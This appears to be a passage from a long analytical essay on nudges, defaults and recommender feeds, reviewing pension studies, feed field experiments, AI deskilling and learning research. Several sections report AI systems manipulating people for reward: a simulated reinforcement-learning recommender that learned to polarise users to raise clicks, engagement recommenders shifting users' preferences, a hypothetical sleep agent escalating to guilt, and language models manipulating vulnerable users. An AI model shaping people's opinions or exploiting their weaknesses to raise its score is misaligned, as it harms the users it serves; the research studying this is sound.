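The best long-run evidence on defaults comes from pensions. Early studies typically measured saving among people who stayed with the same employer. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Using the approach suggested by the early studies, they estimated that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% when they accounted for what happened over the following years.

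Several things reduced the effect over time. Employees hired under the old rules increased their contributions on their own and partly caught up. In a larger set of 21 pension plans, only 43% of employees went along with the first automatic increase. Many employees left their jobs before they were entitled to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Some of those withdrawals were involuntary, since firms may close very small accounts, but the pattern doesn't suggest that employees had become more committed to saving.

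Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, also found that the gains from automatic enrolment at 12 months had shrunk by month 36, although enrolment still made savings markedly less unequal. Choukhmane had predicted in an earlier summary that the lifetime effect on wealth would be negligible except among the lowest earners. In Britain, Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, studied the randomised roll-out of automatic enrolment to about 160,000 small employers. Each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so borrowing offset about a fifth of the gain, but employees also defaulted on fewer loans.

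These results make defaults look less powerful, but also less intrusive, because someone who wants to spend the money usually finds a way eventually. A default can change attitudes, as it did for the employees in Afghanistan, but it can also leave people much as they were, as it did for the American leavers.

### The case against nudging, and the replies

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that some choice architecture is unavoidable. A canteen has to put some dish first, and a pension scheme needs a rule for people who never return the form. Since any arrangement will influence somebody, they think the designer may as well choose one that helps. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* answers that intervening on purpose brings responsibilities that an accidental arrangement does not. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch go further, writing that deliberate shaping "still imposes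 the will of one agent on another" even if the accidental arrangement would have influenced people just as strongly (quoted by Collins in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*).

The argument from unavoidability works better for the pension form than for Ruth's phone. The form needs a default (unless the employer makes everybody choose), but a phone doesn't need a bedtime lock. On the other hand, an arrangement can hardly be called accidental once its designer knows what each alternative would do, as a company whose agent has arranged thousands of evenings often will.

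Hausman and Welch object mainly that nudges work without giving people reasons. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, quotes their concern that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing". They admit that a persuader may succeed through a soft smile or an air of authority instead of a good argument. But they see a large difference in aim between someone who is trying to convince Ruth and someone who counts on her not thinking.

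The philosopher Neil Levy replies that many nudges do give reasons. A default can work as a recommendation, and it is sensible for a busy person to follow one from a competent source. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine likewise rejects the charge that nudges are manipulative or disrespect us as rational beings. Andreas Schmidt, another philosopher, defends nudges by arguing that mental shortcuts are often a rational way to cope with limited time and attention, so surroundings that fit those shortcuts can support rational agency.

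This defence succeeds where the default works as advice. In Afghanistan the default was assigned by lottery, so it carried no recommendation, yet it was still very effective. People who stay at a randomly chosen savings rate because the sums are tedious are not responding to a reason for choosing that rate. Parmer adds that even when people reason well, a designer can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. If the designer of a shopping app preselects a delivery option to earn a commission, and Ruth sensibly trusts that option, the designer has exploited her good sense.

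Luc Bovens, who compares nudges with subliminal images in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), argues that a watchful person should be able to spot each nudge as it happens. On his view, a government's announcement that it uses nudges is not enough. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* gives a similar test: the people affected should be able to work out who is behind the nudge, what it is for and how it works. Ruth's lock passes if her agent tells her about it. A reordered feed would probably fail, since the list looks much the same whoever benefits from its order. Transparency need not make nudges useless, because the Afghan default had its full effect on people who had watched the lottery assign it.

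Transparency also matters to the worry about power. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt considers the objection that nudges let governments impose their will without proper control because they are less conspicuous than taxes or bans. He thinks democratic oversight can solve this, and adds that companies already nudge people with far less oversight, so public nudges may be needed to counter private ones. Even if this argument justifies nudging by governments, it doesn't justify nudging by a company's AI agent, which nobody has elected.

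Bovens also asks whether nudging builds moral character. Someone whose canteen always puts the fruit in front may never learn to resist the cake. Schubert (2015) considers this a deeper problem than any single loss of autonomy, because people form their character through the choices they make over a lifetime. Supporters of boosts, which train people to choose better, stress the same point. The evidence is limited and mixed. The Afghan employees were more willing to save after a period of saving by default, which is the opposite of what Bovens fears. But many American employees hired without automatic enrolment raised their contributions on their own, so the default partly replaced decisions that people would have made anyway. Neither study measured whether people became better or worse at making decisions.

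The economist Robert Sugden questions the standard that planners use, Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves", which seems to refer to the preferences people would have if they were well informed, attentive and self-controlled. He doubts that removing a person's errors would reveal a consistent set of preferences. At noon, Ruth wants to sleep that night, but at eleven she wants to watch another episode, and we can't assume from psychology that she has a fully rational self whose preferences would settle the matter. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), Hausman also rejects these "purified" preferences as the planner's standard, though he still looks for a way to justify some paternalistic nudges.

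Goldin and Reck show in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity* that the best default depends on whether people stick with it from preference or by mistake. If from preference, the best default is the one that the fewest people will want to leave, but if by mistake, it can be one that pushes people into choosing for themselves. Active choice isn't always a reliable guide to what people want. Brot-Goldberg and Layton, who studied drug insurance for older Americans, found that people rarely chose actively, and that when they did, it was largely because of passing fluctuations in attention. They conclude that paternalistic defaults would probably help these people.

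An agent that Ruth has asked to help her sleep is in a better position than a government planner, because it has a stated wish to work from. It still has to favor what she wants at noon over what she wants at eleven at night, but Ruth had already made that choice when she asked for help.

Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, connects these objections to the evidence on effect sizes, arguing that if nudges do less good than people thought, their moral harm doesn't shrink in proportion. A hidden nudge is just as hidden when it fails, so a weak one may be harder to justify than a strong one. This gives defenders of nudging a reason to make it more effective, and fitting each nudge to the person is an obvious way to try.

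### Fitting the nudge to the person

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for choice architecture that software adjusts continuously, using data about the person it is steering. The system arranges the options, records what the person does, updates its prediction and rearranges the options. Ranked feeds work this way, and a pension form or a phone lock could too.

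Personalizing nudges is attractive because their effects vary from person to person. Suppose Ruth's lock screen had ten versions, each of which got a different tenth of users to put the phone down and had no effect on anyone else. A trial of any one version would show a gain of ten percentage points, but a system that could match each user to the right version would get everyone to put the phone down. Real differences between people are far less neat, but the example shows how individually weak nudges could have a strong effect when matched to the right people.

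Sunstein has proposed AI "choice engines" that would help people choose products such as cars and appliances by supplying facts they lack and correcting for common errors, such as ignoring running costs. The pension research gives a reason for something similar. A single default treats employees with expensive debts the same as those with money to spare. An agent that could see their accounts might enrol only those with money to spare and help the others pay off their loans. Sunstein also recognises the danger that the companies behind choice engines would use what they know about people to exploit their ignorance and biases.

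Continuous adjustment also weakens the usual safeguard, that a nudge must be easy to refuse, because a person who can refuse each nudge may still be unable to stop the system from searching for one that works. Suppose the system's score depends on whether Ruth keeps her phone locked. She unlocks it with one tap on Monday, so on Tuesday it asks her to confirm. On Wednesday it reminds her how tired she felt at work, and on Thursday it shows her a photograph of her children. She can dismiss each screen in a second, so each is a nudge by the standard definition. But the system uses each refusal to choose what to try next, until it finds something she doesn't refuse.

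The search also need not distinguish a reason from a weakness. If guilt about her children gets Ruth to lock her phone more often than facts about sleep do, a system scored on locked phones will favour guilt. The designers may be exploiting her guilt without having decided to or knowing it. If the score covers many weeks, the system can also raise it by making Ruth more responsive to guilt, the incentive Carroll and colleagues describe in their model.

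Such a system will be harder for outsiders to check. Everyone at Ruth's firm gets the same pension form, so a union or a journalist can read it and object, but only Ruth sees Thursday's screen, and she doesn't know what her neighbour saw. Her own impressions are not a complete safeguard either, because participants in the *Annie, Are You Okay?* experiment noticed the tailored advice but did not rate the AI lower for it.

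Ruth could avoid a shop's countdown timers and preselected extras by sending an agent to choose for her, but they may affect the agent instead. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Cherep, Maes and Singh gave language models a choice task previously used with people, and added defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. The models were much more susceptible to these nudges than the human participants were. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their choices but did not eliminate this susceptibility.

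In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had models shop on a simulated website and varied its layout. The models favoured products in the top row, though they differed over which column they preferred. They avoided products labelled "sponsored" and favoured those the site endorsed. Small changes to a product's description could win its seller a substantial share of the purchases. The experiments used models from 2025, so they don't show how susceptible current agents are.

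If Ruth asks such an agent for blackout curtains, a seller can influence what she gets without changing anything about her. The agent's choice becomes her default. She can send the curtains back, but she would have to find the label, repack the box and decide what she wanted instead.

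## Feeds that learn from the people they influence

Ruth's social media feed involves hundreds of small decisions every evening, whereas buying curtains is a single one. Whatever she opens, lingers over or scrolls past becomes training data for the next ranking. But what she has read may also have changed what she wants to read, in which case the updated system is predicting the choices of a slightly different person.

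Suppose two of the twenty posts she sees one evening are about a plan to build flats nearby. She opens one because she recognises the street in the photograph. The next evening she sees four such posts, and by the end of the month she follows two campaigners and is furious about parking. Each evening the system changes only a list on her screen, so each ranking is environment-shaping. Over the month, though, the rankings give her a new interest and some strong opinions.

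A recommender system's records may not show whether it found a user's interest or created it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical data about them, so it has no basis for treating them differently when deciding whether to recommend an article on federal politics. If Bob reads enough of these articles to become interested, the data will look as though he had been interested from the start.

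The means reading permits each ranking, so it permits the whole series. The aims reading may not permit the series, depending on whether the system gets its score partly by changing Ruth.

### A simulated feed that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender that manipulates people's opinions to increase their long-term engagement. Their formal test compares two versions of the same training, one in which recommendations can change users' later preferences and one in which they cannot. If the resulting systems would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the first system is exploiting user tampering.

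Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether a standard learning algorithm would do this. The system makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. One of the five invented users, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. They also included a rule that showing left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposing side tends to raise their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

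Under this rule, polarising people can increase clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 40% to 75%. Those eight bring in 0.8 clicks on average, and the remaining 22 articles, all left-wing, bring in 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Showing only left-wing articles would bring in 12.

With left-wing users, the algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them mainly left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it learned to show mainly left-wing articles first and then mainly right-wing ones. The centrist user got centrist articles, because the rule gave the system no way to polarise a centrist. The algorithm used the same strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on.

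Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. This less manipulative strategy earned about as much reward, and they find it worrying that training kept arriving at the manipulative one anyway. But the alternative also polarises users somewhat, because about three of its ten random recommendations to a left-wing user come from the right-wing source. It therefore benefits from the same effect by accident.

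The simulation shows that a learning algorithm can find and exploit such an effect if it exists, but not that real people respond this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research in which seeing opposing views hardened people's own. But when Levy (2021) asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, they became slightly less polarised, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

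### Predicting the drift before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that before launching a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change its users. A company can use its existing records of which items each user saw and which they chose to train a model that infers users' preferences and predicts how they will develop. It can then use the model to simulate how those preferences would develop under the new recommender.

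They define some "safe shifts" in preferences and flag any predicted change that departs far from them as worrying. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur with random recommendations, which they call the natural preference shift. They then train the recommender on a three-part score that measures how well the items a user chooses suit their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. A feed that turned Ruth into a fan of something she would never otherwise have liked would do well only on the first part.

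Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. At each step, users shift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while still giving some weight to their present ones. The researchers adapted this assumption from an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences. The table gives average scores, which may not add up exactly because of rounding.

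| Recommender | Suits current preferences | Suits initial preferences | Suits natural preferences | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, three-part score | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, three-part score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender that optimized only for engagement got the most engagement, but with items that hardly suited users' original tastes. Adding the other two parts of the score reduced its engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both safe courses. The short-sighted recommender that optimized only for engagement pushed users in the same direction as the long-term one, though less far, so a short horizon reduced the drift without preventing it.

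These results rely on direct access to the simulated users' true preferences, which no company has for real people. When Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated recommenders with the learned model instead, the one with the three-part score still came out ahead. But the model overestimated the other recommender's total, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such a model might pick the better of two recommenders and still badly underestimate how much harm the worse one would do.

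The "natural" baseline is also questionable, because a random feed influences people too. In this simulation, it moved users towards the part of the circle opposite the one that the engagement-driven recommenders favoured. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless changes. If Ruth's feed introduced her to choral music and she came to love it, the score could penalise the feed for this, whereas a path-specific objective would not.

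### What happens when researchers alter real feeds

Field experiments can show how much feeds change real people, although most measure only political effects. Many look at affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually measure this by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

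A recent experiment used Bluesky, a social network that lets people install custom feeds. The researchers built one feed that promoted whatever attracted engagement and a more representative one that showed fewer posts from the accounts an engagement feed usually amplifies, regardless of what they posted. A third group got posts in reverse chronological order. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts after the 2024 American election than those with the chronological one. They also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. Yet they did not interact more with toxic or emotional posts, so their clicks would have revealed little about the feed's effect on them. People with the more representative feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement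 feed did.

Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to test five ranking methods on people's Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) feeds during the same election. Two favoured constructive posts, and one of these also pushed down hostile ones. The others inserted news from a range of outlets, posts that contradicted party stereotypes, or posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. Across all five, the thermometer gap between the parties shrank by an average of 1.5 degrees. People became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

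The clearest evidence of the feedback loop comes from an experiment on X in 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to use one or the other, chosen at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

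| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The algorithm did not measurably change which party people supported or how they felt about each party. Switching it off also had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because those people kept the accounts they had followed. The algorithm had shown users more conservative posts and more posts from political activists. Some users followed those accounts, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with chronological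 feeds containing 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

So part of the algorithm's influence persisted in people's surroundings, through the list of accounts they had built themselves. However, the two groups may also have differed from the start. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select, and people who select it may react differently to what they see. Gauthier and colleagues checked that age, education and similar characteristics did not explain the result, but could not rule out differences in personality.

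A narrower change can affect feelings as well as opinions. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw, according to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Moving them down the feed made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and adding more of them made people 2.5 degrees colder. The first effect is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About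 three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

Other experiments have found little or no effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated the video recommendations people saw on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes.

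Researchers working with Meta altered Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 American election. In separate experiments, they replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes affected polarisation or a range of other political attitudes. People given the chronological feed saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less.

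| Experiment | People | Time with the altered feed | Political effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluesky (Kellogg Insight) | 2,000 | 8 weeks | Engagement feed led people to overestimate hostility between parties |
| Facebook, Reddit and X (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Slightly less polarisation |
| X algorithm on or off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 4,965 | About 7 weeks | More conservative opinions when switched on; no change when switched off |
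| Hostile posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1,256 | 7 days, after 3 days with the usual feed | Warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Imitation YouTube (Liu and colleagues) | Nearly 9,000 | 23 minutes of viewing on average | None detected |

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because the researchers changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues singled out one kind of post that seemed likely to make people hostile. A chronological feed changes everything at once, so the other changes may hide any benefit from showing fewer hostile posts. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly attributes the effect to amplifying one category of content, not to algorithms in general.

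The experiments also measured different things. Opinions about a current event may be easier to change than party loyalty, which could explain why X's algorithm affected the first and not the second. The experiments varied greatly in how much of a person's media use they changed. Twenty-three minutes of video is very little, and even the six-month trial changed only what people saw on a computer, while most social media use happens on phones.

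Researchers also can't estimate the effect of years of use by multiplying the effect of a week. If people became two degrees warmer every week, they would cross the whole thermometer in a year, so the effect has to fade or level off. Comparing the two browser-extension trials suggests that it does. Participants in the longer trial had usually spent at least three or four months with an altered feed by the final survey, yet the average shift was no larger than after one week in the shorter trial. The comparison is rough because the trials altered feeds in different ways. Still, Stray and colleagues think they probably measured a stable effect, since users tend to finish adjusting to a change of algorithm within about three months.

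That gives some reassurance about steady drift, but it doesn't show what feeds have already done. Many participants, including many in the comparison groups, had used ranked feeds for years before the studies began. The Meta trials could show the effect of removing the algorithm in 2020, but not what participants would have been like if they had never used it. Only the X users who started with a chronological feed came close to showing the effect of switching an algorithm on, and they too lived among people whose feeds had been ranked for years.

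Short trials also leave the behaviour of people outside them largely unchanged. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might write different posts to suit it, and users would see different posts from their friends. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to reduce polarisation further if a platform adopted one of their rankers. By the same reasoning, a ranking that rewards anger could do more harm across a whole society than it does to one participant in an experiment.

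The field experiments provide even less evidence about the changes in the simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated what people want to click on, and Carroll and colleagues simulated people's tastes, but in most of the experiments researchers asked about politics. None followed people for years to see whether their interests changed. The lists of accounts people followed on X are the closest thing to a record of changing tastes. Average effects can also hide much larger effects on a few people, as when Williams and Carroll's language models learned to manipulate only the most vulnerable simulated users.

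The trials also don't show user tampering. They show that feeds influence people, but X's algorithm might have made users more conservative merely because conservative posts attracted more clicks. To find out whether it had learned to change people in order to get more clicks later, researchers would have to compare it with the algorithm that the same training would have produced if users could not be changed. A company could try this in a simulator, but it would need a good model of how its users change. The influence is wrong under the effects reading either way, but the field experiments don't settle whether it is wrong under the aims reading.

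### Handing over the controls

One remedy is to let people turn off personalised ranking. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things like someone's interests or behaviour. A platform could comply by sorting posts by time or general popularity. If Ruth chose this version, her past responses would no longer determine what she sees next, and no one would have to decide which of her preferences are authentic.

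The Act does not require platforms to make this version the default, and defaults matter here as they do for pensions. In the American trial on X in 2023, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college education and to use X for serious news. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, an optional feed will mostly help people who already pay attention to how they get their news.

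Switching off the algorithm may not undo its influence. Seven weeks on the chronological feed did not shift the views of people who had been using the algorithm, and they kept following the same accounts. If Ruth wanted her feed back as it was, she would also have to decide which of the accounts she follows to keep. A platform could help by marking the ones she first found through a recommendation. But by now she might like all of them and have no reason to remove any.

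People could also choose a different ranking instead of turning ranking off. Piccardi and colleagues' extension reorders posts within seconds, without the platform's cooperation. The researchers have released the code, and Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) suggests that users may one day control their own algorithms this way. For now, tools like this work only in a web browser, so they cannot reorder the feed on Ruth's phone.

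A ranking that reduces polarisation can also make a feed less pleasant. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, participants reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of two methods, one that inserted news and one that inserted posts challenging stereotypes. Another method, which promoted constructive posts and pushed down hostile ones, reduced polarisation about as much as inserting news did, with no significant loss of enjoyment. This may be because it only reordered the existing feed, while the other two replaced some of it with posts from accounts the person had not chosen to follow.

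Such remedies can themselves be attempts to change people. Stray and colleagues designed four of their five ranking methods to make people less polarised, and they acknowledge that this raises serious ethical and political questions. On the aims reading, those four methods are person-shaping, even though they only rearrange or replace posts. The representative feed on Bluesky is less clear, because its designers wanted to correct an imbalance between accounts, but also to learn whether this would correct people's beliefs about one another. If Ruth installs a depolarising feed knowing its purpose, she has chosen the change herself. A platform that gave everyone the same feed would need another justification, even if it moved each person by only a degree or two.

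## How changed surroundings change habits, skills and wants

A feed can change opinions through other people's words. Living with a lamp or a calendar for long enough can also change a person, even though neither contains an argument. If Ruth's agent dims the lights every evening, she may begin to get sleepy earlier, even on evenings when they stay bright. If it also plans all her weeks, she may become worse at planning them herself.

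### A model with two variables

Let s be how much the AI has changed someone's surroundings, and p how much she now differs from the person she would have been without it. A simple rule connects them:

p tomorrow = (1 − r) × p today + k × s today

Here k is how strongly one day in the changed surroundings affects her, and r is the share of the accumulated change that fades each day. The rule is a much simplified version of the model by Carroll and colleagues, in which one action can change both the world and the person. If the surroundings stay changed by a fixed amount s, p approaches k × s / r. A lasting change in her surroundings therefore produces a lasting change in her unless k is exactly zero, although the change in her may be too small to matter.

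Suppose each dim evening makes Ruth sleepy ten seconds earlier from the next day on (the numbers are invented). The table shows how many minutes earlier she gets sleepy, depending on how fast she reverts to her old pattern.

| Share of the change that fades each day | After 30 dim evenings | After a year of them | A month after the lights return to normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
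| 1% | 4.3 | 16.2 | 12.0 |
| None | 5.0 | 60.8 | 60.8 |

A one-week trial would hardly distinguish these cases, because in each Ruth would get sleepy about a minute earlier. After a year, the same small daily effect would have added up to less than two minutes in one case and an hour in another.

People also act on their surroundings, which can slow or stop the fading. If Ruth now gets sleepy earlier and starts dimming the lights further herself, that pushes her in the same direction as the agent's changes. If her dimming adds back 1% of the change each day, the second row of the table becomes the third. The accounts that people followed after switching to X's algorithm may have worked this way.

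### Habits

Psychologists define a habit as a response that has become automatic through repetition in stable circumstances. Those circumstances then act as the cue. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* (Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina, 2016) describes an experiment with stale popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate far more of it than others did when sitting in a cinema, but not when sitting in a dark room unrelated to films.

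Someone who controls the cues can therefore change the habit without addressing the person. Verplanken and Wood (2006) call this an "upstream" intervention, one that disrupts the old cues and establishes new ones before the person acts. Ruth's agent would do this if it switched off the bedroom television at half past ten every night.

Moving house disrupts many cues at once. Thomas and colleagues compared 18,053 British commuters by how long they had lived at their address. For an otherwise average person, they estimated a 54% chance of driving alone to work one month after a move, 60% after a year and 64% after ten years. People's views about the environment also made the most difference soon after a move. At one month, the chance was 47% for people with strong environmental views and 60% for those with weak ones, but at ten years the gap was only 5 points. Thomas and colleagues attribute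 this to the move weakening the old habit, so that people briefly consult their own views until a new habit takes over.

However, the survey covered each person only once, so it cannot show that anyone changed. The analysis adjusted for age, income and a few other characteristics, but people who have just moved may differ in other ways from those who have not moved for ten years.

In *Old habits die hard* (2015), Walker, Thomas and Verplanken followed the same employees of a British environmental charity as it moved its headquarters to another town. Their travel habits became less automatic straight after the move, even among employees who kept travelling in the same way. Among those who switched, the old habit weakened over the following weeks while the new one grew. According to the University of Bath's *Organisation relocation encourages employees to leave the car behind* (2014), car use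 fell by about half. The new office was much closer to the main railway station, which may explain most of the switching, but not why habits weakened in people who didn't switch. The last survey came only four weeks after the move, and Walker warned that without continued support people would probably go back to driving.

The time it takes to form a new habit varies widely. In a study that Thomas and colleagues cite, volunteers tried to build simple daily habits such as drinking water. Those who measurably formed a habit took a median of 66 days, with a range from 18 to 254, and some people formed none. If an agent changed the same cue for a thousand users, some would form a new habit within weeks and others would still have none after months, and the agent could not easily predict who would be in each group.

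This pathway partly supports the principle, because a new context can loosen a habit and temporarily give people's own views more influence over what they do. But this period is short, and whoever arranges the first weeks in the new surroundings strongly influences which habit forms next.

### Skills

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers King Thamus writing as an elixir of memory. Thamus replies that it will only remind people of things, and that they will come to depend on it. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) retells the story and adds that hardly anyone now considers writing dangerous, since much of what we call knowledge depends on it. The paper raises the same question about assistants. If Ruth can ask her phone when to leave for a meeting, she no longer has to check her calendar, find the address in an email and look up the route. She avoids several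 distractions, but she also stops practising those steps.

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose a skill this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed *without* this software, comparing the three months before their clinics introduced it with the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

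Several things other than lost skill could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. The patients may also have differed, because after the software was introduced more than half were examined with it, and nobody assigned them at random. Budzyń and colleagues have since replied to critics that they designed the study to generate hypotheses.

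A Norwegian trial gives a more reassuring picture. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
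| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors using the software was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they did worse without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. So the loss may be temporary, as in the first row of the table about Ruth's sleep. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect.

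Even if the Polish finding is right, it may not be bad overall. In a letter named after the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a process they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably detects growths, doctors get less practice at spotting them but can focus more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do next. The researchers think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

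Learners have more at stake, because they may never build the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved results in maths practice by 48% but lowered results by 17% in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints largely avoided the loss.

Experiments from 2026 give similar results for adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half of the programmers an AI assistant. The assisted group scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%.

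In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In their second experiment, which corrected a flaw in the first, the assisted group solved 71% of the last three problems and the others 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. In both studies participants chose how to use the AI, so the people who asked for answers may already have been less motivated. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, though, the people who asked for answers had done about as well as the others on a test beforehand.

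Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles. People improved most with no AI, less when help was expensive and least when it was cheap, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Improvement depended less on how often people asked for help than on how long they worked alone before asking.

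A good essay can hide a lack of learning. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 117 people in which those using ChatGPT wrote the best essays but showed no matching gain in knowledge. Writers may not mind, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy AI users considered their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without AI.

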